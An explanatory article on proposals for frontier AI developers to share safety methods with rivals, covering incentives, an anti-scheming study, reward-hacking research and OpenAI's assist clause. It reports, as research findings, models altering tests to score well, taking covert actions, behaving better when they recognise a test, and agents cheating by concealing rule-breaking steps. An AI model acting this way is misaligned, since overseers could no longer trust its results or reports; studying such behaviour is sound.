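# Proposals to make frontier AI developers share safety breakthroughs with their rivals

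## What it means to share a safety breakthrough

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models also research how to keep those models from causing harm. When one of them finds a technique that works, its rivals may find it useful too, since they train similar models and face similar dangers. But these companies compete for customers and staff, and the one that found the technique generally has no duty to tell the others. Companies, academics and policy researchers have proposed several ways to share such findings: promises by one developer to help another, agreements within a group, a government office that would pass methods on, and laws that would open research to outsiders or compel a company to license it.

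### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's statute, listed in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure capability, a company that trains a highly capable model with less computing could fall outside the definition. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

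A *safety method* is a technique that makes a model less likely to cause harm. It may be a training procedure, a safeguard or a monitor, such as a second AI model that reads an AI agent's actions and stops the agent when it tries to access a computer without permission.

A *safety breakthrough* is a new safety method, or a finding that leads to one, that markedly lowers a serious risk. An example would be a way of training models that all but ended their attempts to deceive the people overseeing them. The California statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" is one possible standard for "serious". It covers the risk that a single incident kills or badly injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. There is no similar standard for "markedly",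 and people will disagree about which results count as breakthroughs.

*Risk information* is knowledge of a danger, as distinct from a remedy. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of risk information that the industry body's member companies agreed in March 2025 to exchange: exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company can warn a rival about a jailbreak without sharing the training procedure that stops it from working. Sharing the procedure is usually more expensive.

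In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways developers could work together, and separates the disclosure of incidents and near-misses from the exchange of alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend), evaluation metrics and best practices. The distinction is not always clear. A large collection of jailbreaks can serve as training data for a defence, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members have shared, but does not describe them.

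### Why one company's method leaves the danger in place

Suppose five developers each run a 2 per cent chance per year of a failure bad enough to hurt people everywhere, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 9.6 per cent. One of the five then finds a method that cuts its own chance to 0.2 per cent. The combined chance falls only to 7.9 per cent if that developer keeps the method to itself, but to 1 per cent if all five adopt it.

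The numbers are invented, and real developers are not interchangeable. If most of the danger comes from the most capable model, and its developer already has the method, then much of the benefit arrives without any sharing, but only until other companies' models become as capable.

A failure can also harm people other than the company and its customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and AI could produce very large ones. A faulty system inside critical infrastructure could injure people who never dealt with its developer, the damage could exceed anything the company or its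 insurer could pay, and some of the victims might not yet be born and so could not sue. A company that looks only to its profits when deciding how much to spend on safety will count only the harm that would come back to it as lost sales, fines or damages.

Economists usually describe the benefit side of this problem using the concept of a *public good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good by two properties: one party's use leaves just as much for others (non-rivalrous), and nobody can keep others from enjoying it (non-excludable). A stable climate has both properties, while an oil reserve has neither. Ocean fish stocks are open to everyone but run out. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its owner can shut people out, which makes it a club good.

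A safety method that its inventor keeps secret is a club good with one member, because the inventor can withhold it from rivals even though their use would not use it up. Once the inventor publishes a complete account, the method becomes a public good. The lower risk of catastrophe is a public good even while the method is secret, because no company can limit it to its own customers. Blomquist and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that markets may supply too little safety, since the developer bears the cost but cannot capture the whole benefit, and every other actor is tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

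Companies therefore invent too few safety methods, and the ones they do invent spread too little. Requiring companies to share their methods would directly address the spread, but it may not increase invention, and could even reduce it if companies expect to give away whatever they find for nothing. Paying the inventor, as a compulsory licence would, partly addresses that worry.

The argument predicts some sharing, but too little. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor with so much to gain from a public good that it supplies the good whether or not others contribute. They apply the idea to states, but a developer sufficiently afraid of a rival's accident would be in the same position. That fear is plausible, because one company's disaster can ruin public trust in all of them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation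 on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, describes how the American nuclear industry responded to the Three Mile Island accident by setting up and paying for a body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

It is hard to establish what frontier developers hold back. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* reports statements by current and former employees that some safety research stays unpublished, partly for public relations reasons, or is released only after a long embargo. The post calls this evidence limited and anecdotal, and it lists innocent explanations, including that publishing takes time and that some results would help an attacker. It also cites a 2025 study of self-driving car companies that were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons. The parallel is useful but inexact, because crash data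 is information about risks, not a method for reducing them. Companies that guard such data have at least as much reason to guard a method that cost them more to produce.

### Sorting the proposals

Three questions separate the proposals from one another.

A company may share a safety method by its own choice, under a contract with other companies, because a broker decides it should, or because the law requires it. Which of these applies determines who can refuse. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a developer that cares little about safety has little reason to sign one that requires any sacrifice. A law can bind unwilling developers, but someone has to specify in advance what they must disclose. The California statute requires large developers to publish how they approach the mitigation of catastrophic risks, but it also lets them redact trade secrets, so a rival may learn that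 a safeguard exists without learning how to build it.

A developer could share a safety method with one rival, a select group of developers, all developers, or the public. Sharing it more widely puts it to use in more places, but also exposes it to people who would study a safeguard in order to defeat it.

Although the proposals share a purpose, they differ considerably on whether the leader should help the followers or the followers should help the leader. Helping the followers makes their models safer, but may also help them catch up. Helping the leader strengthens the company closest to the most powerful systems, which is reassuring only if that company is careful.

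The table compares the five main arrangements on these questions. An *assist clause* is a developer's promise that, under stated conditions, it will stop competing with another developer and help it; OpenAI's Charter contains the best-known one. A *clearinghouse* is a body that receives information from developers, filters it and passes it on to others. *Total research transparency* is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make public nearly everything an AI researcher can see, except the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A *compulsory licence* is a legal order that lets others use a protected invention in return for payment.

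| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives | Which way help flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist clause | The developer that makes the promise, then a contract between the two companies | One rival | From a follower to the leader |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A contract among member companies; sharing is voluntary | A club of signatories | Any direction within the club |
| Clearinghouse | A broker, which filters what it receives | The developers it serves, possibly all of them | From whoever holds the method to the rest |
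| Total research transparency | The law | The public, rivals included | Mostly from leaders to followers |
| Compulsory licence | The law, by an order against the owner | Rivals that obtain a licence and pay | From the owner to its rivals, with money going back |

Unlike the other proposals, OpenAI's version of the assist clause has the company that has fallen behind help the leader. It applies when another project comes close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI does, and it would not require the leader to share its own breakthroughs. The Forum's agreement differs from the other four in what it covers. Its stated categories cover risk information, and it was not designed for sharing methods.

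Another difficulty applies to the whole table, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues note that the aim of spreading safety advances therefore conflicts with the aim of limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. The commenter takes it to be a large share of the safety work at the leading companies. It also helps them build better products, so they probably do not want to publish it by default.

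### The early case for cooperation

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, made the academic case in 2019. They argued that customers, courts and regulators each give companies less reason than usual to make their products safe when the product is AI. Buyers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, and developers may not be able to measure the risk either. Regulators know less than the companies, and companies can move abroad.

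Competition then makes matters worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, each company has a reason to cut safety work that slows it down. When one developer does so, the others follow to keep up, and they finish in much the same order as before but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to gain by cutting corners. They argue that drug companies, which also value speed, have not cut corners in the same way because regulation and liability already make them pay for much of the harm their failures cause.

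They set the problem out as a game between two developers. Each can cooperate, which here means keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperation is rational when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if it defects against a cooperating rival, and *d* its payoff if both defect. Five factors favour cooperation, one for each term: high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a smaller loss at *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

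With made-up payoffs of *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, defection yields one point more than cooperation whatever the rival does, so trust alone cannot make cooperation the better choice. If a safety method shared from outside reduces the resources that safety requires, the careful company loses less ground when its rival cuts corners, so *b* rises to 0.5. Skipping the work also gains a company less, so *c* falls to 2.5. Cooperation is then the better choice whenever a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that solutions to safety problems from joint research lower both exposure and advantage.

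"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four strategies: conducting joint research, correcting false beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. The paper is therefore only in part an argument for sharing methods with rivals. OpenAI's companion piece stresses that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete" but by taking proper precautions, which a company could do without telling anyone how. The paper also acknowledges obstacles to joint research, including the difficulty of separating research ideas, data and code from a company's product plans and infrastructure.

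The analysis assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which the authors admit may be false. In many markets latecomers do better because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes. The model also treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. In practice a developer might underinvest without realising it, or its rivals might be unable to tell whether it had kept its word. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good conduct and punish bad, though very rapid progress would leave them fewer chances to do so.

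Askell and colleagues say the problem is harder when the frontrunners are close, because a small gain in speed can then change who is ahead. The rivalry has become fierce since they wrote. In 2025, Felstead described the leading companies as racing furiously to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and as offering ever larger pay packages to researchers who might help them win.

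## What a rival needs to use a safety method, and what the developer gives up

A safety method consists partly of things a company could send in an email and partly of knowledge that researchers carry but nobody has written down, which is one reason developers pay researchers so much. These parts differ greatly in how useful they are to a rival and how much they disclose about the company that shares them. A developer that publishes a one-line result gives away little, but if it also shares its training data and graders (the programs or models that score answers during training), it may disclose how it builds its products.

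### The layers of a method

The simplest layer is the *finding*, a statement that some cause has some effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from research on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that its code should pass. The researchers observed that models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways, while models that never learned it did not. When they added training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models that hacked scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack.

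A rival that hears only this finding can start its own experiments and skip some dead ends. It learns almost nothing about how the other company trains its models, except perhaps that they hack their rewards too.

But a finding is easy to misapply. The same researchers also tried to give a model the same belief by training it on synthetic documents, artificial texts that treat reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, including in debate and under adversarial prompting, and it judged its own hacking less harshly. Even so, the hacking made the model misaligned. A rival that had heard only that a model should believe hacking is acceptable could have chosen this ineffective method, and its checks on the model's beliefs would have indicated success.

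The *procedure* removes that ambiguity by giving the steps. For inoculation prompting, a team adds the instruction to the training tasks where the model might hack, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. A competent team with a similar training setup could attempt the method from this description. The description discloses little beyond the stage at which the developer intervenes.

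The *recipe* is everything another team needs to reproduce the result: the data, graders, settings and order of steps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the research to AI agents and had to decide what a recipe should include so that people could check the work. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), out of a smaller model. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the training objective, how it built its data and the settings it used. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected any paper that omitted a detail a reader would need to repeat the run.

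A further experiment suggests that the valuable part of a recipe may fit in a small file, which a company could easily send or lose control of. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten faults in the study. The alignment stages of published pipelines for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data. Chen and colleagues measured only those ten faults, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples can align a model in general.

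A recipe also discloses more than the method. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes the 2025 study of self-driving car companies by Sandhaus and colleagues. The people they interviewed worried that the way a company collects, stores and labels its data shows how it will later use the data, and often reveals key parameters of its models. A frontier developer's safety data would probably be just as informative, because a rival could infer from it which tasks the developer trains on, how it grades answers and what its previous models got wrong.

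The *training environments and tools* are the simulated tasks, tests, graders and software with which a team develops a method. With these a rival can look for a recipe of its own. Chen and colleagues gave their agents three to five public tests for each fault and scored each trained model by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For a test *b*, this was

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

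where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.4 on a test with a maximum of 1 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.6, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing the behaviour that one test measures and neglecting the rest.

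Tests of this kind are worth a lot to anyone who can search cheaply for a method that does well on them. Five agents worked on each fault for at most 48 hours, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so a search cost less than $1,000 plus the computing power for training. On a test that no agent had seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

Ideas alone were less valuable. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, implemented each faithfully and scored it the same way. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For three of those seven, no idea both improved safety and passed a check that the model had not become less capable. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers had one attempt each while the agents'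 result was the best of about 150. That difference matters for sharing, because a rival that receives an idea without good tests is in much the same position as those researchers.

The remaining layer is the *know-how of staff*, such as which results are noise, which settings ruin a training run and which promising approaches have already failed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents tried well over a hundred other methods for every one that succeeded, and a rival that receives only the successful method does not learn why the others failed. The agents recorded their attempts in a shared forum, but a human team may leave much of this unwritten. Universities are less likely to provide such experience than they once were because AI companies increasingly do the safety research themselves, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

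Some know-how spreads between companies even without deliberate sharing. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This would help companies whose staff live near one another, but probably not developers in China. A company that wanted to pass on know-how deliberately would have to lend people, which is the most revealing form of help because an engineer who understands the safety training usually understands the rest of the training as well.

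### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, one of the best-documented safety results from a frontier developer. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because such a model would try to hide this, the researchers measured what they called covert actions, which are easier to observe. These include secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

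They used a procedure that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The developer writes a specification, in this case a short set of principles against covert action and deception, and teaches the model to reason about it before acting. The model first produces answers with the specification in its prompt. The developer selects good answers and trains the model on them with the specification removed, so the model has to recall the principles itself. Then, during reinforcement learning, a grader that has the specification rewards answers that comply with it.

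The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed considerably from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. The rate for the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

Those large reductions may overstate the change in behaviour. The models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, they found that its presence lowered the rate of covert action and its absence raised it. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they thought they were being checked. They also did not study the most worrying case, a model that already had strong hidden goals and was trying to protect them.

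A rival that reads the paper gets the finding, the procedure, the principles and descriptions of the tests, but not OpenAI's models from before and after the training or the reinforcement learning system that produced them. It would have to build its own training examples and grader, and find which settings work on its own models. It would also have to read those models' reasoning closely, because both the training and the checks for test awareness depend on reasoning that people can follow. If its models' reasoning is harder to follow, the rival could copy every published step and still be unable to tell whether the method had worked.

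Chen and colleagues released more. Their code and benchmarks are public, and most of their target models were small and had downloadable weights, so another team could repeat an experiment with one graphics processor and about half an hour of training. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults at once in two bigger open models, the larger with 72 billion parameters. To repeat the test on Claude Opus 4.8, however, an outsider would need Anthropic's early version of the model, so in this study, as in the other, the part closest to a commercial product is the hardest to reproduce.

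### Why safety methods improve the product

Safety training often makes models better for customers, so a company that gives it away can lose a commercial advantage. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Its inventors meant it to make AI systems act as people intend.

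OpenAI used human feedback to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, about 85 per cent of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples, the figure was still 71 per cent. The judges even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

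For a company that sells access to models, this meant that a safety technique had done more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size. OpenAI had already made the InstructGPT models the default on its paid service by January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the change, described them as better at following instructions, more truthful and less toxic. The technique later made chatbots practical, and *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that their profits paid for more capability research. By publishing the procedure, OpenAI gave its competitors a safety method and much of the basis for a rival product.

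Training against reward hacking is also valuable for both safety and business. Customers who ask for working software don't want a program that cheats to pass its tests, so a developer that reliably stops the cheating has a better product to sell. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists such methods among those that companies may be reluctant to let rivals use.

A developer would give up less of a commercial advantage by sharing inoculation prompting than by sharing a method that stops models from hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation prompting limited the damage that hacking did to the models' wider behaviour, but the models still learned to hack. A customer would notice little direct benefit from the method in ordinary use, although the danger it reduces may be greater than that of the hacking itself.

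The ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied vary in a similar way. Business customers would pay to avoid hallucination, sycophancy, privacy violations and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. It is harder to attract customers by reducing power seeking. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* explains that a customer bears only a tiny part of the catastrophic risk that its supplier creates, and so has little reason to choose a supplier for reducing it. The post's writer replies that the two kinds of failure overlap, because a model that takes computing power for unauthorised tasks is both a sign of worse to come and an expense that any business would want to prevent.

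On this account, companies will guard most closely the methods that fix everyday defects, and will have less commercial reason to guard those that matter only in a catastrophe. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it against what companies publish. It also leaves out that a company may want to hide dangers from the public, most of all catastrophic ones.

### What companies hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management delayed some papers by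 up to six months and blocked others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the withheld work included results in which Google's models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These accounts all come from one newspaper investigation, so they do not corroborate one another. They also concern AI research in general rather than safety methods specifically. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and research on a model's weaknesses is risk information. The reports show that a frontier developer delays publication for competitive reasons, and it probably treats commercially valuable safety methods the same way, but they do not name a safety method that DeepMind withheld.

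*On closed-door AI safety research* gives inconsistent testimony about how much safety work developers publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as abuse and help with biological weapons, and that most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who researches catastrophic risks at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its work on those risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to catastrophic risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution. At Anthropic, two researchers said that staff were largely free to publish, and that they weighed the usefulness of a result against the work of writing it up.

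These statements are compatible if OpenAI publishes most of its long-term research but keeps its everyday safety engineering to itself. That would fit the commercial argument, since everyday safeguards are part of the product. But much of this engineering may just seem too minor to write up. Adler and the policy researcher describe a reluctance to publicise dangers, which doesn't bear on whether companies share remedies.

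The post suggests other motives for secrecy. A company may want to have safer models than its rivals, or a head start if the law becomes stricter. It might also find a method that works but is too expensive to use, and keep quiet so that nobody asks why it doesn't use it. That secrecy would be especially harmful, because a rival with different costs might have adopted the method. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for silence, since accounts of how AI systems misbehave can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn to predict such behaviour from themselves.

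The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most systematic comparison of companies' conduct, grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and the other five a D or D−. The indicators behind those grades include the instructions companies give their models, reports of incidents, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation, but none measures whether a company gives competitors usable safety methods. The Index assesses technical safety research under "existential safety", where no company received more than a D+ and six received an F. That grade also reflects each company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers, so a low mark is not evidence of secrecy.

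Nobody outside the companies can count the safety methods they have kept to themselves. The post proposes that auditors bound by confidentiality inspect companies' internal safety research, and that researchers track how many safety papers each company publishes over time. A drop could mean that the company is doing less safety research or that it is hiding more of it.

### Whether safety can be separated from capability

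Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is more hopeful about sharing than these findings suggest. He argues that the techniques that make an AI system benign are largely distinct from those that make it intelligent, so rival countries could share the first kind while keeping their other work secret. No government wants AI to take control from people, so each would gain if the others succeeded in preventing it. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his proposal for international research institutes devoted to training benevolent AI. He thinks attempts to keep a system more intelligent than people submissive will fail, so he has also urged researchers to give machines something like a mother's concern for her child, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

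Other researchers doubt that the separation holds. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* accepts that cooperation on safety can benefit both sides, but warns that some techniques have "capability externalities", meaning they make models more powerful as a side effect. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* raises this concern about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its writer supports the research, but expects that understanding models well enough would help people build stronger ones. He proposes that researchers keep such insights within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities, and he concedes that this would slow research. The most extreme version of the objection is that any technique for steering a powerful system is itself a capability,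 because a system that does what its owner wants is more useful for every purpose.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating two problems as one. A safety method can make a rival's models more capable, as human feedback did. Explaining a method can also reveal other information, such as how the inventor builds its training data, even if the method itself adds no capability. Hinton's claim addresses only the first problem, but a company deciding whether to share the details of a method has to consider both.

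He is often right about findings. Knowing that a prompt about hacking keeps a model from becoming misaligned does not help anyone build a more intelligent model. Sharing the anti-scheming principles with every developer would not improve any model's mathematics or programming. Human feedback is an exception, because the procedure alone was enough to improve a rival's product.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how much safety methods raise capability. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The agents still reduced all ten faults, so safety improved without an evident loss of capability. But the researchers checked only for losses, so the study was not designed to detect a gain. Such tests would also miss some of the commercial value of a model that had stopped inventing facts.

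Recipes fit Hinton's account less well, even when the method has no effect on capability, because the data and settings come from the company's own training. Removing everything specific to that training may leave too little for a rival to reproduce the result. Environments vary in how well they fit. A simulated office in which a model could deceive its manager tests honesty, but with a different grader it could also train a more capable office assistant. Know-how is the hardest to separate, because an engineer who knows the safety method also remembers the company's other work.

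### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments faced a version of this problem with *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting them to some of its weapons in the early 1960s. It had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. American officials let the Soviets know about the concept. The United States later decided not to give the technology to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan after 2001, although it gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security.

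In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains much of this history by the technology itself. The idea of a coded lock is simple enough to convey in a speech. But a sophisticated lock is part of the weapon, so helping another country install one requires long contact between specialists, who have to exchange tacit knowledge and may reveal how their warheads work. Both sides therefore need more trust than they would to share a description. Pakistani officials, for example, feared that an American device might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons.

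The locks are a particularly favourable case for Hinton's view, because a lock does not increase a bomb's explosive power. Even so, sharing more than the basic idea was difficult because of the disclosure it required. A frontier developer that wanted to help a rival apply anti-scheming training would face the same obstacle, and might meet the same suspicion. If the developer supplied a trained grader or a dataset instead of an explanation, the rival would have to make sure that nothing in it would weaken the rival's models or make them favour the developer.

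The comparison has limits because AI developers compete for the same buyers, so a rival could use a safer chatbot to win customers. Safer Soviet missiles posed no such commercial risk to the United States. It was also fairly clear what a lock had to do, while researchers still disagree about whether the fall in covert actions reflects a lasting change in the model. A company could go to the trouble of transferring a safety method and later discover that it only teaches models to recognise tests.

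### Sharing less than the whole method

A developer unwilling to share its training recipe could share its tests instead. Tests disclose much less about its training, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that a rival could use them to find a recipe cheaply, at least for faults that are easy to measure. The rival would need several tests, because the agents in that study got no improvement that carried over to new situations when they trained against only one. Some tests would also have to be hidden from the rival to guard against cheating. Of the study's 1,601 agent runs, 2.4 per cent involved cheating, which included building training data to imitate the test and concealing a step that broke the rules. A company under pressure to show good results would also be tempted to cheat, so the developer that shares its tests may have to write new ones to keep its own measurements meaningful.

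Tests are a weaker substitute when the fault is hard to observe. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, which they contrast with tasks such as scalable oversight. Scheming is one of the harder problems because models can recognise that they are being tested. If a rival received the 26 evaluations from the anti-scheming study and trained its model until it passed them, the rival would not know whether the training had removed the covert behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

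Sandhaus and colleagues propose a more general version of partial sharing for the car industry, with tiers that separate knowledge essential to safety from design insights that a company may keep. For AI, the finding, procedure and tests would be natural candidates for sharing, while the recipe would be shared only in special cases. A rival would then have to repeat the expensive part of the work. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions that a safety team may understand a technique better and apply it more carefully if it has had to develop the technique itself. But a small developer, or one that cares little about safety, might not do the work at all.

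Another compromise is to delay publication. A company could use a method in its own products for six months, profit from being first, and then release the full recipe. The company gives up less than it would by publishing immediately, and the added risk to everyone else depends on how dangerous models are in the meantime. If the inventor in the earlier example of five developers waits six months before sharing, the chance of at least one disaster during the delay is about 4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if all five adopt the method immediately. The recipe may also lose its value during the delay if rivals move to models on which the old settings no longer work.

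Payment would let a company share a method immediately without bearing the whole loss. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks for publishing research that demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests, and Sandhaus and colleagues recommend subsidies for data collection. Rivals could also pay each other directly, but a buyer can hardly judge a method's worth before seeing it and has less reason to pay afterwards. Under a compulsory licence, a court or agency would set the price.

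That price is hard to set because the methods vary so much in commercial value. If a rival could find its own remedy for sycophancy with a search costing around $1,000, an existing remedy is worth little more than that. A method such as human feedback is worth a large part of a business, and its inventor would want compensation to match. A fund that paid according to commercial value would spend most of its money on methods that companies already have good reason to develop. Paying for reductions in catastrophic risk instead would require a way to measure them, which nobody yet has for scheming. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel ordinary product research as safety research to collect the money.

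## Promises to stop competing and assist a rival

A developer can also promise in advance to help a competitor without payment, as OpenAI did in the assist clause of its Charter. The company first published this short statement of principles in April 2018, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The clause concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI before it did.

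### The conditions and who would judge them

The word "project" could cover a company, a university group or a government programme. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so the standard could be relative or absolute. Under an absolute standard, even the most careful rival might not be careful enough. OpenAI could then reject all of its rivals, given the low grades for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index.

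OpenAI's view of its competitors makes it less likely to judge one of them favourably. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. They named xAI, Meta and Google among the competitors spending heavily on AI.

The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" is also ambiguous when two developers are equally likely to build AGI soon. If OpenAI and a rival each have a 60 per cent chance of building it within two years, the rival has come close, but OpenAI could say that it is just as close. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so it has not bound itself to that number.

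OpenAI left the details of the help to "case-by-case agreements". A promise to stop competing could mean giving up on building AGI, ending all training of frontier models, or withdrawing products such as ChatGPT. The help could include staff, computing power, safety research or money.

| Condition | Who would judge it | What they could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious | OpenAI | Whether the rival must be safe enough, or only safer than others |
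| The rival is close to AGI, and closer than OpenAI | OpenAI, partly on evidence that only the rival holds | What counts as AGI, how fast progress will be, and who is ahead |
| The two companies agree on terms | Both companies | Which activities OpenAI must stop, and what it must provide |

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but the Charter provides for no such panel. Willison reports that the provision on Microsoft's rights apparently ended on 27 April 2026.

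Two honest companies could easily disagree about the trigger. Suppose OpenAI and an imaginary rival, Birch, give their best models the same large set of office projects. Birch's model completes 60 per cent of them to a professional standard and OpenAI's completes 50 per cent. Both companies accept these results.

Birch's managers think there is an 80 per cent chance that their model will complete nearly all such projects within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that a model this good would outperform people at most economically valuable work. Multiplying the two gives a 60 per cent chance of AGI, so in their view the trigger has been met. OpenAI's managers put the first chance at 70 per cent because they expect progress to slow a little. They put the second at 65 per cent because they doubt that office projects are representative of work such as nursing, building or running a company. This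 gives them a chance of about 46 per cent, so they continue to compete.

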